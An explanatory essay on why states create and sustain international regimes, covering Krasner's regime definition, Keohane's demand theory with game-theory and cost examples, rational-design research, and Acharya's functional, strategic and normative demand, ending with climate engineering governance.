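# Why global governance arises and progresses: demand-based theories and what they imply for AI

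## Global governance, regimes and the language of supply and demand

Global governance is the making of rules and the solving of problems across borders without a world government. States do most of this work, alongside the international organisations they have founded and a growing number of companies and campaign groups. It covers matters ranging from the fee for delivering a foreign parcel to the spread of nuclear weapons. Political scientists disagree about why it exists, since nobody can force a state to take part. Demand-based theories hold that governments support common rules because they expect to benefit from them. Rival theories emphasise who has the power to set up such rules, ideas, domestic politics, or the tendency of institutions to grow. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments are still working out which common rules they want, if any.

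The practice of global governance is older than the term, which Weiss and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking Global Governance?*, trace to the 1990s. A scholarly book titled *Governance without Government* and an international commission launched by Sweden brought the term into fashion then, although Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global governance*, finds a few uses in the 1970s. It soon meant so many things that one scholar defined it as "virtually anything". The most workable description that Weiss and Wilkinson offer is the capacity of the international system to provide "government-like services" without a world government. Koenig-Archibugi similarly distinguishes governance, which is setting up and running rules that help people or states to coordinate and cooperate, from a government, which is an organisation that administers and enforces such rules. The two usually come together within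 a country, but governance between countries exists without a government.

### Treaty, organisation, regime

The international post shows how a treaty, an international organisation and a regime differ. In the 17th and 18th centuries, countries exchanged mail mostly under bilateral agreements. By the 19th, the web of agreements had become so complex that it was holding back trade, according to the Universal Postal Union (UPU), which now sets the rules for international mail. The United States Postmaster General called a conference in Paris in 1863, where fifteen countries settled some principles but failed to reach an agreement. In 1874 Heinrich von Stephan, a German postal official, prompted a second conference, in Bern, where 22 nations signed the Treaty of Bern. The treaty made their countries a single postal territory for the exchange of letters.

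The treaty is a written agreement between states. The organisation is the UPU, which has a headquarters in Bern and 192 member countries, and which according to the UPU (2018) became a United Nations agency in 1948. The regime is harder to point at. It consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area. That wording condenses the definition by Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, who wrote of "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" and allowed that some of them might be unwritten. The four parts look like this when one applies them to the post:

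| Part of a regime | Krasner's meaning | In the post |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beliefs about facts, causes and what is right | Letters should cross borders as if within one territory |
| Norms | Standards of behaviour, put as rights and obligations | Each country delivers the others' mail and has a right to payment for it |
| Rules | Specific instructions to do or not do something | The rates of that payment |
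| Decision-making procedures | The usual ways of making and carrying out joint choices | Votes of the member countries |

*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) points out that an organisation such as the UPU can act, for example by convening a congress, while a regime such as the postal regime cannot. A regime also doesn't have to match a single treaty. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the guidelines of the countries that export nuclear goods, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and several regional treaties.

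Of the four parts, principles and norms define a regime, so Krasner treats new rules under old norms as a change *within* the regime, and new norms as a change *of* regime. A regime weakens when its parts become inconsistent or when practice drifts away from them. In his example, governments that bug embassies weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but by doing it secretly they concede that the norm stands. Groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval challenged the norm itself.

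Critics have found the concept of a regime too loose, and the political scientist Susan Strange called it "woolly". Part of the trouble is that regimes are hard to identify. A researcher who infers a regime from how states behave cannot then use the regime to explain that behaviour. Shared expectations are hard to observe, and written rules may be ignored in practice. Hasenclever and colleagues report one compromise, which is to count a regime as existing when governments refer approvingly to explicit rules, even if they don't follow them scrupulously. This is probably the best available option for testing theories about demand, though it will count some regimes that exist mainly on paper.

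### Anarchy, externalities and free-riding

In this field, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. Civil aviation, for example, is orderly, and 193 countries cooperate through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which helps them agree on technical standards. But according to ICAO, each state's authorities still have sovereign responsibility for interpreting and applying those standards.

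Anarchy matters because states keep affecting one another. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) says an externality exists whenever an actor does not bear all the costs of its behaviour or does not reap all the benefits. The usual example is a factory whose smoke drifts over a border. A court or a tax can make the owner pay for harm within the factory's own country, but a neighbouring country harmed by the smoke has to bargain.

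A public good, such as a healthy ozone layer, benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it, and one user's enjoyment does not leave less for others. Public goods encourage free-riding, which means enjoying what others' cooperation produces without contributing. Suppose each of ten states can spend 3 units on cleaner air, and each state's spending brings 1 unit of benefit to every one of the ten. If all contribute, each receives 10 units of benefit for the 3 it spends, a net gain of 7. But a state that stops contributing saves 3 and loses only 1. If every state stops for this reason, none of them gains anything. Keohane argued that policy coordination itself has many features of a public good, so we should expect states to produce too little of it.

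### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, describes the obstacles more precisely. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets. Higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma fits two governments that would each like the other's market open and their own protected.

| | B opens its market | B protects its market |
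|---|---|---|
| **A opens its market** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A protects its market** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by protecting, whatever B does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 1). B is in the same position, so both protect and get 2 when they could have had 3. A promise does not help, because each has a reason to break it. Repeating the game can help. If B answers a breach by protecting its market for good, A gains 1 unit now and loses 1 unit in every later round. Let *d* be the weight that A gives to the next round relative to the current one. The later losses then add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half, so a state that cares that much about the future will keep its promise. The states therefore need help with enforcement, which consists of clear prohibitions, monitoring to catch breaches, and a penalty. Under anarchy, the penalty is usually that the other members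 withhold their own cooperation.

In a coordination game, states want to make the same choice and disagree, at most, about which one. For example, two allies may need a common equipment standard after each has already built to its own.

| | B uses standard 1 | B uses standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses standard 1** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses standard 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both states use the same standard, neither gains by leaving it, and secret cheating would be pointless. The institution therefore needs little policing, but it has to supply a focal rule, an option that each state expects the other to choose. Hasenclever and colleagues cite NATO weapons standards and the allocation of radio frequencies as examples. States can still quarrel bitterly over whose standard to adopt.

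The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Here it is for two states deciding whether to hold back from an arms build-up:

| | B holds back | B builds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds up** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, but each risks being the only one to hold back. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A expects 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from building up, so restraint is at least as good for A only when *p* is at least one half. The states therefore need assurance, meaning reliable information about each other's intentions and conduct. Hasenclever and colleagues call this an assurance game and cite the arrangements by which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to avoid starting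 a war by accident.

A body that only circulates information may therefore be enough in a stag hunt but fail badly in a prisoner's dilemma. Martin, in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, likewise argues that multilateral institutions suit coordination problems better than problems like the prisoner's dilemma. In practice, it is hard to know which game one is in. A government that wrongly believes its rival would cheat whatever it does will treat a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma and arm itself.

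All three tables also assume that each state cares only about its own number. If A and B care only about the gap between their numbers, mutual openness (3, 3) and mutual protection (2, 2) in the trade example are both worth zero, so the states have no reason to cooperate. Krasner therefore held that regimes have no place where states seek only to outdo one another.

### Supply and demand

Demand for a regime is how much states want it and what they would give up to have it. Supply is the ability and willingness of some actor to organise, pay for and uphold it. Keohane took these terms from economics to correct an older theory, which held that strong regimes appear when a single state dominates. He argued that this theory dealt only with supply and did not explain why governments would want regimes.

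The market comparison is apt because states, like shoppers, can decline to join a regime or leave one, whereas a citizen who loses a vote must still obey the law. Keohane therefore expected states to join the regimes that make them better off on balance. He also recognized that states are unequal. Powerful states shape the options available to weak ones, and some regimes, such as cartels, exist to benefit their members at outsiders' expense.

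He also warned that supply and demand were a metaphor. Unlike bakers and their customers, the states that want a regime are likely to be the same ones that supply it, and whatever makes them want it more may also make it easier to provide. Researchers therefore can't infer demand from the number of regimes that exist, because a missing regime may mean that no state wanted it or that none would do the work of creating it. They need other evidence of demand, such as what governments asked for and offered to pay before the regime existed.

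More than thirty years later, Acharya (2016), in *Rethinking Demand, Purpose and Progress in Global Governance*, complained that scholars had become absorbed in "who governs" and had lost sight of "why govern". They studied the growing number of institutions, companies and civic networks, and often took it for granted that somebody wanted what these produced. That complaint would be unfair to Keohane's work, but it is easier to accept as a description of where much of the field's attention had gone since.

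### Creating, joining, deepening

"Why govern?" covers several questions, and evidence on one can mislead us about another. We can ask why a regime forms, why a particular state joins it or stays, and why governance later deepens, with more rules and firmer obligations, or decays.

In the case of the post, demand for international governance came before its supply. The tangle of bilateral agreements explains why governments wanted a postal union, but the tangle already existed in 1863, when the Paris conference failed, so need alone does not explain the success of 1874.

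Joining an existing union is a different calculation from founding one. Linking 22 countries in pairs takes 231 separate agreements (22 × 21 ÷ 2), and linking 192 takes 18,336. The more members a union has, the more separate agreements a state avoids by belonging to it, so a government may sensibly join a union it would not have bothered to found.

The United States faced this problem in 2018. Its government objected to "terminal dues", the payments that postal services make to each other for delivering small packets and bulky letters, saying that the rates put American businesses at a disadvantage. The White House announced that the country would withdraw from the Universal Postal Union (UPU) over one year and set its own rates. Leaving would have meant negotiating bilateral agreements, according to *Compromise ensures U.S. remains in the Universal Postal Union*, published by the National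 Association of Counties, an American local-government body. In September 2019 the members agreed to speed up rate increases and to let countries that import a lot of mail declare their own rates. The United States withdrew its notice on 10 October (UPU, *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union*, 2019). In Krasner's terms, the members changed a rule and kept the norm that posts pay one another for delivery. The episode is good evidence about why a state stays in a regime and how a large member can use the threat of leaving, but it provides very little evidence about why the regime began.

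A postal union can also decay while keeping its treaty and all its members, if they send each other less mail. In October 2026 the UPU warned that American customs changes had cut international shipments and concentrated traffic among fewer countries (Arete News, *U.N. postal agency warns tariffs and conflict shrink global delivery routes*, 2026).

Theorists answer these questions differently. In the functional view that Keohane developed, states build regimes because regimes make worthwhile agreements easier to reach. A broader account of demand adds that states also want governance to gain an advantage over others, or because they think it is right. Theorists of power reply that strong states supply the rules, or impose them, and that what other states want matters much less. Theorists who stress ideas hold that norms and expert knowledge shape what governments believe their interests are.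 Scholars of domestic politics trace demand to the voters, firms and campaigners to whom governments answer. Others look to the institutions themselves, whose staff and existing rules can lead to further governance that no state originally asked for.

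## Functional demand for regimes that make agreements easier

Functional demand is the wish for governance because it solves a shared problem that states cannot solve alone. Countries along a polluted river have an obvious reason to want an agreement about the river, but this does not explain why they would want a regime. Governments have to agree on a regime too, which takes effort, and Keohane started in 1982 by asking why they would do this when they could negotiate each agreement as the need arose.

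The United States, Japan and the European Community negotiated particular tariffs under the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty at the centre of the trade regime before the World Trade Organization (WTO). These rules belonged to a wider set of arrangements that also covered money, energy, investment and aid. Keohane described specific agreements as "nested" in these larger arrangements and asked what purpose the larger ones served.

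He argued that governments demand regimes only when they want agreements and something makes those agreements hard to reach. Governments that wanted no agreements would have no use for a framework in which to make them. Nor would they need one if agreements took no effort, since they could settle each problem as it came up.

### The inverted Coase theorem

To find out what that was, Keohane turned to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people can often deal with externalities by bargaining, without a government telling them what to do. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984), the book that developed the theory, illustrates this with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry could avoid it by drying clothes indoors for $20,000.

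If the law makes the factory liable for the damage, it will spend the $10,000. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it, say, $15,000 to stop, which leaves each $5,000 better off than if the laundry had moved its drying indoors. Either way, the soot stops at the lower cost, and the law only determines who pays.

Sovereignty works roughly like a right to pollute, because it leaves the cost of an externality with the country that suffers it. One could conclude that the victims will pay the polluters to stop and that nobody needs a regime. But Coase's result depends on a legal framework that settles who is liable, perfect information, and zero transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, making side-payments and checking compliance. (A side-payment compensates a party that would otherwise lose from a deal.) Keohane turned the theorem round. If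 all of Coase's conditions held, separate agreements would do the job, so a regime can be of value in making agreements easier only if at least one of the following is true:

- there are no clear rules of liability
- information is costly or incomplete
- transaction costs are positive.

Transaction costs, incomplete information and unclear legal liability are always present in world politics. The laundry example shows how each can prevent a mutually beneficial deal. Stopping the soot at the factory saves $10,000 compared with drying indoors, so if the negotiations cost more than that, the deal is not worth making. If the laundry cannot tell whether the factory has fitted a filter, it may refuse to pay. And if each owner believes the law is on his side, they may never discuss a price.

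Keohane thought regimes mattered much more as settled frameworks for negotiation and as sources of information than as ways to establish legal liability. Sovereign states can overturn any rule of liability, so a regime can supply only "bits and pieces of law".

His 1984 book adds that bargaining can be too easy. Suppose three states are dividing 90 units and any two of them can decide the split. A and B agree on 45 each. C, left with nothing, offers A 50 and keeps 40. B then offers C 45, and so on. If making and breaking deals takes no effort, this may never end. A useful regime therefore has to make some bargains easier and others harder. GATT did both by giving governments a standing forum for cutting tariffs and by prohibiting discriminatory trade deals except under specific conditions. A government could still make a forbidden deal, but the rules then justified retaliation by the others.

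### When a regime pays for itself

A regime saves on each agreement but costs something to set up. Keohane expected regimes to develop only where separate agreements would cost more than the same agreements made inside a regime plus the cost of creating it. Let *a* be the cost of a separate agreement, *r* the cost of one made inside the regime, *F* the cost of setting the regime up and *n* the number of agreements. The regime pays when

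*n* × *a* > *F* + *n* × *r*, or equivalently *n* > *F* / (*a* − *r*).

If a separate agreement costs 10, an agreement inside the regime costs 4, and the regime costs 60 to set up, then each agreement made inside it saves 6. Ten agreements recover the setup cost, and the regime is cheaper from the eleventh.

This sum treats the agreements as independent, but they often affect one another. A country may be harmed by cutting its industrial tariffs unless others cut their agricultural ones, and a navy's passage through a strait may depend on what governments decide about territorial waters in general. Keohane used "issue density" to mean the number and importance of linked issues in a policy area. Where density is high, negotiators who make separate agreements have to keep checking each against the rest, while those working within a regime can check each against a single set of rules.

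Suppose checking one separate agreement against another costs 1. With *n* agreements, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check. Assume the cost of 4 inside the regime already includes checking against the common rules.

| Number of agreements | Separate, issues not linked | Separate, issues linked | Inside a regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 7 | 70 | 91 | 88 |
| 10 | 100 | 145 | 100 |
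| 11 | 110 | 165 | 104 |
| 20 | 200 | 390 | 140 |

Links between issues lower the threshold from eleven agreements to seven, and by the twentieth agreement a regime costs just over a third as much as having none. This reasoning underlies Keohane's main hypothesis that greater issue density increases demand for regimes, and for broader ones. He expected demand to grow with interdependence because countries that depend heavily on one another tend to have many linked issues.

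The numbers in the table are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Keohane conceded that density is difficult to measure because nobody can say exactly how large a "policy area" is, but he thought one could fix a definition of the area and trace the density within it over time.

Regimes also make side-payments easier because of how governments divide work among ministries. If one ministry handles fish and another handles steel, the fisheries ministry will resist a deal that gives up something on fish to gain something on steel. Governments tend to organise their departments along the same lines as international negotiations, so the same officials often handle all the issues under one regime and can trade one against another. But issues under different regimes may become harder to link than they would have been with no regimes at all.

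Density can also make a regime harder to supply. Keohane's example is the law of the sea negotiations of the 1970s, where the many links between issues made agreement harder. In the numerical example above, if links between issues double the set-up cost from 60 to 120, the threshold rises from seven agreements back to eleven, where it stood without any links. Greater density may therefore raise demand without leading to more regimes.

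A regime that is worth its cost to its members as a group also needs somebody to organise it. Across twenty unlinked agreements, the regime in the example saves 120 and costs 60. A state that receives a tenth of the saving gets 12 and will not pay the 60 by itself, while a state that receives more than half of it might. Here the argument about demand connects with hegemonic stability theory, the older theory about a single dominant state.

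### What governments need to know about each other

Keohane paid particular attention to information. In a pure coordination game, states benefit from being frank about what they want. In other situations they may gain by misleading each other, and he described three problems, drawn from economics, that can then prevent agreement.

The economist George Akerlof described one of them, asymmetric information, using the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are bad, and a buyer would pay $10,000 for a good one and $4,000 for a bad one but cannot tell them apart. She will offer no more than the average, $7,000 (less if she dislikes risk). An owner who wants at least $8,000 for a good car will keep it, although the buyer would have paid that if she had been sure the car was good. Governments can fail to agree for the same reason. If one suspects that the other knows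 more, it will expect to be cheated and may turn down a fair deal.

Moral hazard arises when an agreement encourages worse behaviour, as when people with insurance take less care of their property. In Keohane's example from international banking, a central bank can hardly let its country's largest banks fail, so those banks have a reason to make risky loans at the central bank's expense. Similarly, a country that can count on its allies' oil in an emergency has less reason to build up a reserve.

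The remaining problem is deception and irresponsibility. Some governments sign agreements they do not intend to keep. Others intend to keep them, but can do so only while conditions stay favourable. The governments most eager to join may also be those with much to gain and little to contribute. Weak states, for instance, are keen to join agreements to share research results, but these agreements will fail without the strong states that do most of the research.

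A regime can reduce all of these difficulties. Its rules give governments a standard for judging one another's conduct, its monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, and a secretariat can give every member the same information. A regime that covers many issues also makes cheating on any one of them less attractive. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. It might well give in if nothing else were at stake, but it could lose foreign markets for its semiconductors if it broke the trade rules.

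When Keohane wrote this, GATT members had invoked the agreement's provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively, because a government that punishes another usually hurts itself too. He relied more on reputation. A government that breaks its word will find it harder to make agreements in future, even if nobody punishes it.

Governments most need to find out how firmly their partners are committed, which diplomats are trained not to reveal. In Keohane's phrase, they need to "know their partners, not merely know *about* them". He therefore thought the American government's openness had an advantage, although American officials complained that its leaks put it at a disadvantage. Foreigners could see for themselves whether an American commitment was genuine, whereas they would discount a secretive government's promises much as a buyer discounts a used car. In the 1984 book he conceded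 that a very open government might look too disorganised to carry out what it promised. He also expected cooperation to become harder when an issue gained prominence in domestic politics, because political appointees would take over from the officials who knew their foreign counterparts.

### Generalised commitment

Even with good information, many useful deals would fall through if each one had to benefit every party. Suppose that rescuing B from a currency crisis costs A 2 units and is worth 5 to B, and that A may someday need the same help on the same terms. Taken alone, the rescue is a loss for A, and B would struggle to pay for it in the middle of a crisis. But if each rescues the other once, both end up 3 units ahead.

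Keohane thought regimes made this possible through what he called a norm of generalised commitment. The norm requires governments to support the regime on the assumption that others will do the same for them later, without working out whether each act is worthwhile. They could not really work that out, since A doesn't know whether it will ever need rescuing. Keohane's example is the Concert of Europe, the 19th-century arrangement among the great powers, in which statesmen were supposed not to press every short-term advantage.

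This is probably the hardest step for a theory of self-interested states. Keohane argues that governments want others to follow the norm, and will follow it themselves if that is necessary to get others to do so. But a government would do better still if the others followed the norm and it did not. Concern for reputation gives it some reason to comply, provided that the others can see who is shirking. Where reputation is not enough, compliance may depend on habits of cooperation that came from somewhere else. Keohane acknowledged that his approach was not the best way to explain how norms develop.

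### Why a regime can outlive its founder

Keohane predicted a long delay between the decline of the powerful states that create regimes and the collapse of the regimes themselves. As officials use a regime, they get to know each other, see one another's documents and learn whose word they can trust. This makes the regime more valuable to their governments, and the added demand can offset the loss of a powerful supplier, at least for a time. He expected the effect to be strongest in regimes with regular procedures, norms of honesty and much informal contact between officials.

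The cost example shows another reason for the delay. Once the founders have spent the 60, they cannot recover it, and the next agreement will cost them 4 with the regime or 10 without it. The regime is then worth using even for a single agreement, though it would not have been worth building for one. It is also hard to replace, because a better-designed rival that cut the cost of an agreement to 3 but also cost 60 to set up would need sixty agreements to recover its setup cost. Keohane concluded that a regime can persist even when all of its members would prefer somewhat different rules.

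He supported this with a model of cartels by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which firms settle into either a high or a low level of cooperation. Reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there. Keohane believed the same was true of the trade and monetary regimes that the United States had sponsored after the Second World War. They did not immediately collapse when American dominance faded in the 1970s.

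The record Keohane describes in *After Hegemony* is mixed. The United States broke the rules of the Bretton Woods monetary system in August 1971, and in his account both regimes weakened over the decade, with more protection for textiles and steel. But the volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and grew faster than their output in every other year. This looks more like slow erosion than collapse. However, Keohane already knew about the delay when he devised his explanation, so these cases illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it.

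### Control and insurance

Most regimes try to control events by regulating the behavior of their members, and often of outsiders too. In the 1970s, for example, the countries that exported nuclear materials formed a "suppliers' club" to stop the materials from spreading. Such a regime needs the backing of states with enough power over the issue and enough reason to use it.

Where states lack that power, Keohane suggested, they may settle for insurance, which leaves the danger in place and shares out the losses. Insurance works only if the danger is likely to strike some members and spare others. Oil importers can help a member whose supplier has cut it off, but there is not much they can do for each other if they all run short equally. Keohane expected more regimes of this kind as American dominance declined, and he gave three examples from the 1970s:

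- Under the STABEX scheme of 1975, the European Community promised help to any of 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states whose earnings from certain exports, such as cocoa or cotton, fell below a set level.
- The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of oil-consuming countries, had rules for the mandatory sharing of oil in an emergency.
- The Financial Support Fund of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would have spread the risk of lending to members in difficulty.

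This is thin evidence for a trend. Only one side gave the guarantee in STABEX, as Keohane pointed out, and the OECD fund never came into operation, so the IEA is the only working example of mutual insurance. The distinction is useful nonetheless, because states that fail to agree on preventing something may still agree on how to share the damage.

### What the theory takes for granted

Keohane acknowledged that he took the demand for agreements as given and explained only when it turns into a demand for regimes. He did not explain why governments want the agreements, which he put down to leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and ideology, among other things. American "internationalists" and "isolationists" differed in their desire for agreements, and the theory does not predict which of them will win.

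The theory also assumes that states share enough interests for some agreement to benefit every essential member of the regime. It therefore applies when costs, ignorance or distrust keep states from a bargain that would suit them all. It does not apply if there is no such bargain, because better information would only make that clearer.

A regime that benefits all its members may still do harm overall, since a cartel or an alliance may hurt outsiders more than it helps its members. Powerful states can also worsen other countries' alternatives before bargaining begins. According to *After Hegemony*, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves during and just after the Second World War and increased its own control over Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the postwar economy. Britain was arguably better off joining the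 resulting regimes than staying out, but partly because the United States had made staying out less attractive.

A regime's usefulness does not prove that governments created it for that use. Keohane saw the danger of explaining institutions by their effects, but argued that the explanation works if the founders foresaw those effects and acted on them.

### From why states build institutions to how they design them

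Keohane's theory explains why states would want common rules, but common rules do not require a formal organisation with a headquarters and a staff. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, argue that such organisations are worth having because they are centralised and independent. A central secretariat can collect every member's reports so that members do not have to collect each other's, and members are more likely to believe the secretariat if no single government controls it. Abbott and Snidal also argue that organisations can represent a community of states and help it put its values into practice and enforce commitments.

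In 2001 this line of thought grew into a research programme on "rational design". *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, starts from the premise that states use institutions to further their own goals and design them accordingly. If so, institutions should differ in ways that match the problems they deal with. The programme examined five features of institutions: who may join, which issues they cover, how far they centralise tasks, who controls their decisions, and how flexible their rules are. It offered 16 conjectures about these features, two of which follow closely from Keohane's concern with information.

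One conjecture is that centralisation increases with uncertainty about behaviour. Threatening to retaliate in kind deters cheating only if states can tell when others have cheated. When they can't, a central body can collect and interpret the facts. WTO members need central authorisation before they retaliate, so other members are unlikely to mistake the retaliation for a new breach of the rules.

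The other is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning uncertainty about an agreement's consequences. Governments that dislike risk will hesitate to sign a rigid agreement if they can't foresee whom it will favour, but they may sign one with an escape clause or a date for renegotiation. The Antarctic Treaty, for instance, allowed changes only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years. After that, when members knew much more about how the treaty worked in practice, any one of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

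Eight case studies, on subjects from prisoners of war to airline routes, compared the conjectures with the evidence. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) report in *Rational Design* that nearly 70 per cent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 per cent strongly negative. The conjecture on flexibility did best, with support from all five studies that addressed it. Of the three studies that considered the conjecture on centralisation and uncertainty about behaviour, two supported it and the third leaned against it.

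The programme's most instructive failed prediction was that states would restrict membership when enforcement was difficult, to keep out free-riders. All three studies that examined this found otherwise. Excluding a state can't solve a problem that the state itself is causing. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, for example, an agreement without Germany is of no use to the Dutch.

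The 70 per cent success rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the contributors concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their own cases and the organisers deliberately did not ask them to test rival theories. A finding that fits rational design may therefore fit another explanation just as well. Koremenos and colleagues themselves concluded that power needed fuller analysis and that the role of domestic politics raised further questions. Intellectual property shows why power matters. An organisation for it already existed, but the countries that produce most patents moved the issue to the WTO, which offered better enforcement. As the theory predicts, they chose the design that worked better, but it was their own interests that it served better.

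Informal bodies, which hold meetings but have little or no permanent machinery, raise the same difficulty. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states use them instead of formal organisations when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, objects that functional arguments like this one rest on weak evidence. He argues that officials in powerful states often favour informal bodies to preserve their own autonomy, and politicians to get round domestic opponents. Both explanations predict that informal bodies will be popular, so choosing between them would require looking at who pushed for a particular body and what they hoped to get from it.

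### Technology as a source of new demand

If demand for regimes depends on demand for agreements, the next question is why governments would want more agreements than they used to. Deudney (2016), in *The Great Descent*, points to technology. He sees global governance as the result of two movements of authority away from hierarchy and towards bottom-up arrangements. Over the past five centuries, states replaced empires, and many states became less hierarchical internally. Over the past century, ideas about international government have shifted in a similar way as people looked for ways to deal with new global problems, which Deudney considers fundamentally related to technological change.

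This fits Keohane's theory and explains part of what he left open. A new technology can create an externality between countries that previously had little to do with each other. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of military aircraft, whose increasing range made peace in the Middle East depend on more states. Each such change gives governments something new to agree about. As these issues multiply and become linked, making separate agreements becomes harder relative to making them within a regime.

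But technology can increase the need for governance without making it easier to supply. Deudney describes a widespread sense of a "governance gap", in which problems grow faster than solutions. He observes that many efforts at international cooperation are weakening even as global problems become more numerous and serious. If need were enough to produce institutions, we would expect these efforts to be growing stronger.

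## Functional, strategic and normative demand

Governments can want common rules for strategic and normative reasons, as well as for the functional reason of solving a shared problem. Keohane had analysed the functional reason, and *Why Govern?*, a 2016 volume edited by Acharya, added the other two. Its contributors covered nine issue areas, from armed conflict to cyberspace. One of them, the political scientist Sikina Jinnah, later turned the approach into a regime-design method called "demand-based governance".

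Fidler (2016), in *Health*, gives the volume's definitions of the two new kinds of demand. Demand is strategic when states "want to maintain or enhance national power and influence". It is normative when norms, rather than power or the need to cooperate, motivate states or non-state actors such as campaign groups.

Climate change is the clearest case of functional demand. It is the ten-state clean-air example on a larger scale, since each country is tempted to free-ride and none can escape the harm unless all the major emitters act. In *Climate*, Jinnah (2016) treats this as the functional reason climate governance emerged within the United Nations in the early 1990s. A further complication is that the countries likely to suffer most, such as many African and small island states, did the least to cause the problem.

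Human rights rules are harder to explain by externalities, because a government that tortures its own citizens may not harm its neighbours. Sikkink (2016), in *Human Rights*, argues that demand for the protection of rights led to the Inter-American Commission and Court of Human Rights and to the International Criminal Court. She also thinks this demand helps to explain why people support global governance in general, though she doesn't claim that human rights are its most important norm. She acknowledges exceptions, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which explicitly kept human rights norms out of its arrangements until 2010.

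The lending arrangements that developing countries built or strengthened after the crisis of 2007–9 are an example of strategic demand. Helleiner (2016), in *Finance*, describes how their officials' distrust of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and rich countries' resistance to reforming how it is run encouraged these arrangements. A larger IMF would have met a need for emergency money alone, so developing countries apparently also wanted a lender that rich countries did not control. Acharya sees a similar pattern more widely, with rising powers such as China, India and Brazil seeking more influence in existing institutions and prepared to set up new ones when they don't get it.

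Acharya's framework also includes domestic politics and regional dynamics, according to The Diplomat's review *Why Govern?* (2017). Both affected finance. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board for work on financial regulation but gave it very little formal power. Helleiner explains that the crisis had made regulation a prominent domestic issue, and that governments had learned from it what a failing bank could cost them. This strengthened their wish to keep control of their own rules, much as Keohane would have expected. In Europe, governments used the IMF to supplement their regional arrangements during the euro crisis.

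The mix of reasons can also change within one area. Fidler finds that demand for health governance was functional in the first half of the twentieth century and became normative during the Cold War. After the Cold War, functional, strategic and normative demand all changed, producing what he calls a "revolution". Yet global health governance still failed disastrously in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–15, so states can have all three kinds of reason to want governance and still not get governance that works when they need it.

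### Where demand was rising and falling

In the book's conclusion, which The Diplomat quotes, Acharya gave a verdict on most of the issue areas:

| Demand for global governance in 2016 | Issue areas |
|---|---|
| Possibly strengthening | Climate change, human rights, global security, atrocity crimes |
| Possibly weakening | Trade, health |
| Static or uncertain | Finance, refugees, health |

He lists demand in health as both weakening and static, and it is not obvious how it could be both. He also found "clear evidence" that crises drove demand in trade, finance, refugees and health.

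These verdicts rest on case studies by specialists who used the same categories but no common measure. The studies also cover different periods. Fidler starts in the late nineteenth century, while Helleiner deals with the years after 2007. So "strengthening" in one row of the table and "weakening" in another may not be on the same scale, and ranking the areas by them would be a mistake.

A more serious difficulty is that much of the evidence concerns institutions, which are the supply of governance and can be a misleading guide to demand. The IMF's resources, for example, grew dramatically in 2009, but the new money initially went unused, partly because borrowers distrusted the Fund. American authorities played the most important part in providing emergency funds. Helleiner therefore concluded that demand had not strengthened or weakened but had changed in content. Governments wanted international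 bodies to work alongside stronger national and regional ones, an arrangement he calls "cooperative decentralization".

The refugee regime raises a similar problem. Betts (2016), in *Refugees*, points out that its core has stayed the same since the 1950s: a convention that defines who is a refugee, and a United Nations agency that supervises how states apply it. But the agency has grown from a small secretariat giving legal advice in Europe into a large humanitarian organisation working around the world. Whether demand appears to have changed therefore depends on whether one looks at the treaty or the agency. The agency's record alone could not answer Betts's question of whether a bigger problem is enough to bring about lasting reform.

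Acharya's verdicts were tentative, and he warned against expecting steady progress. Even so, his verdict on climate change has aged poorly. In *Solar radiation management*, Jinnah and Dove (2025) write of a potential breakdown of international cooperation on climate action.

### From reasons to design: climate engineering

Jinnah (2018) took the framework in a more practical direction, reasoning that knowing why states want a regime should help us work out what it ought to look like. *Why Govern Climate Engineering?* proposes a preliminary framework for governing technologies that would deliberately alter the climate. In it, the functional, strategic and normative reasons for wanting governance are meant to inform which control mechanisms to use and how polycentric the regime should be.

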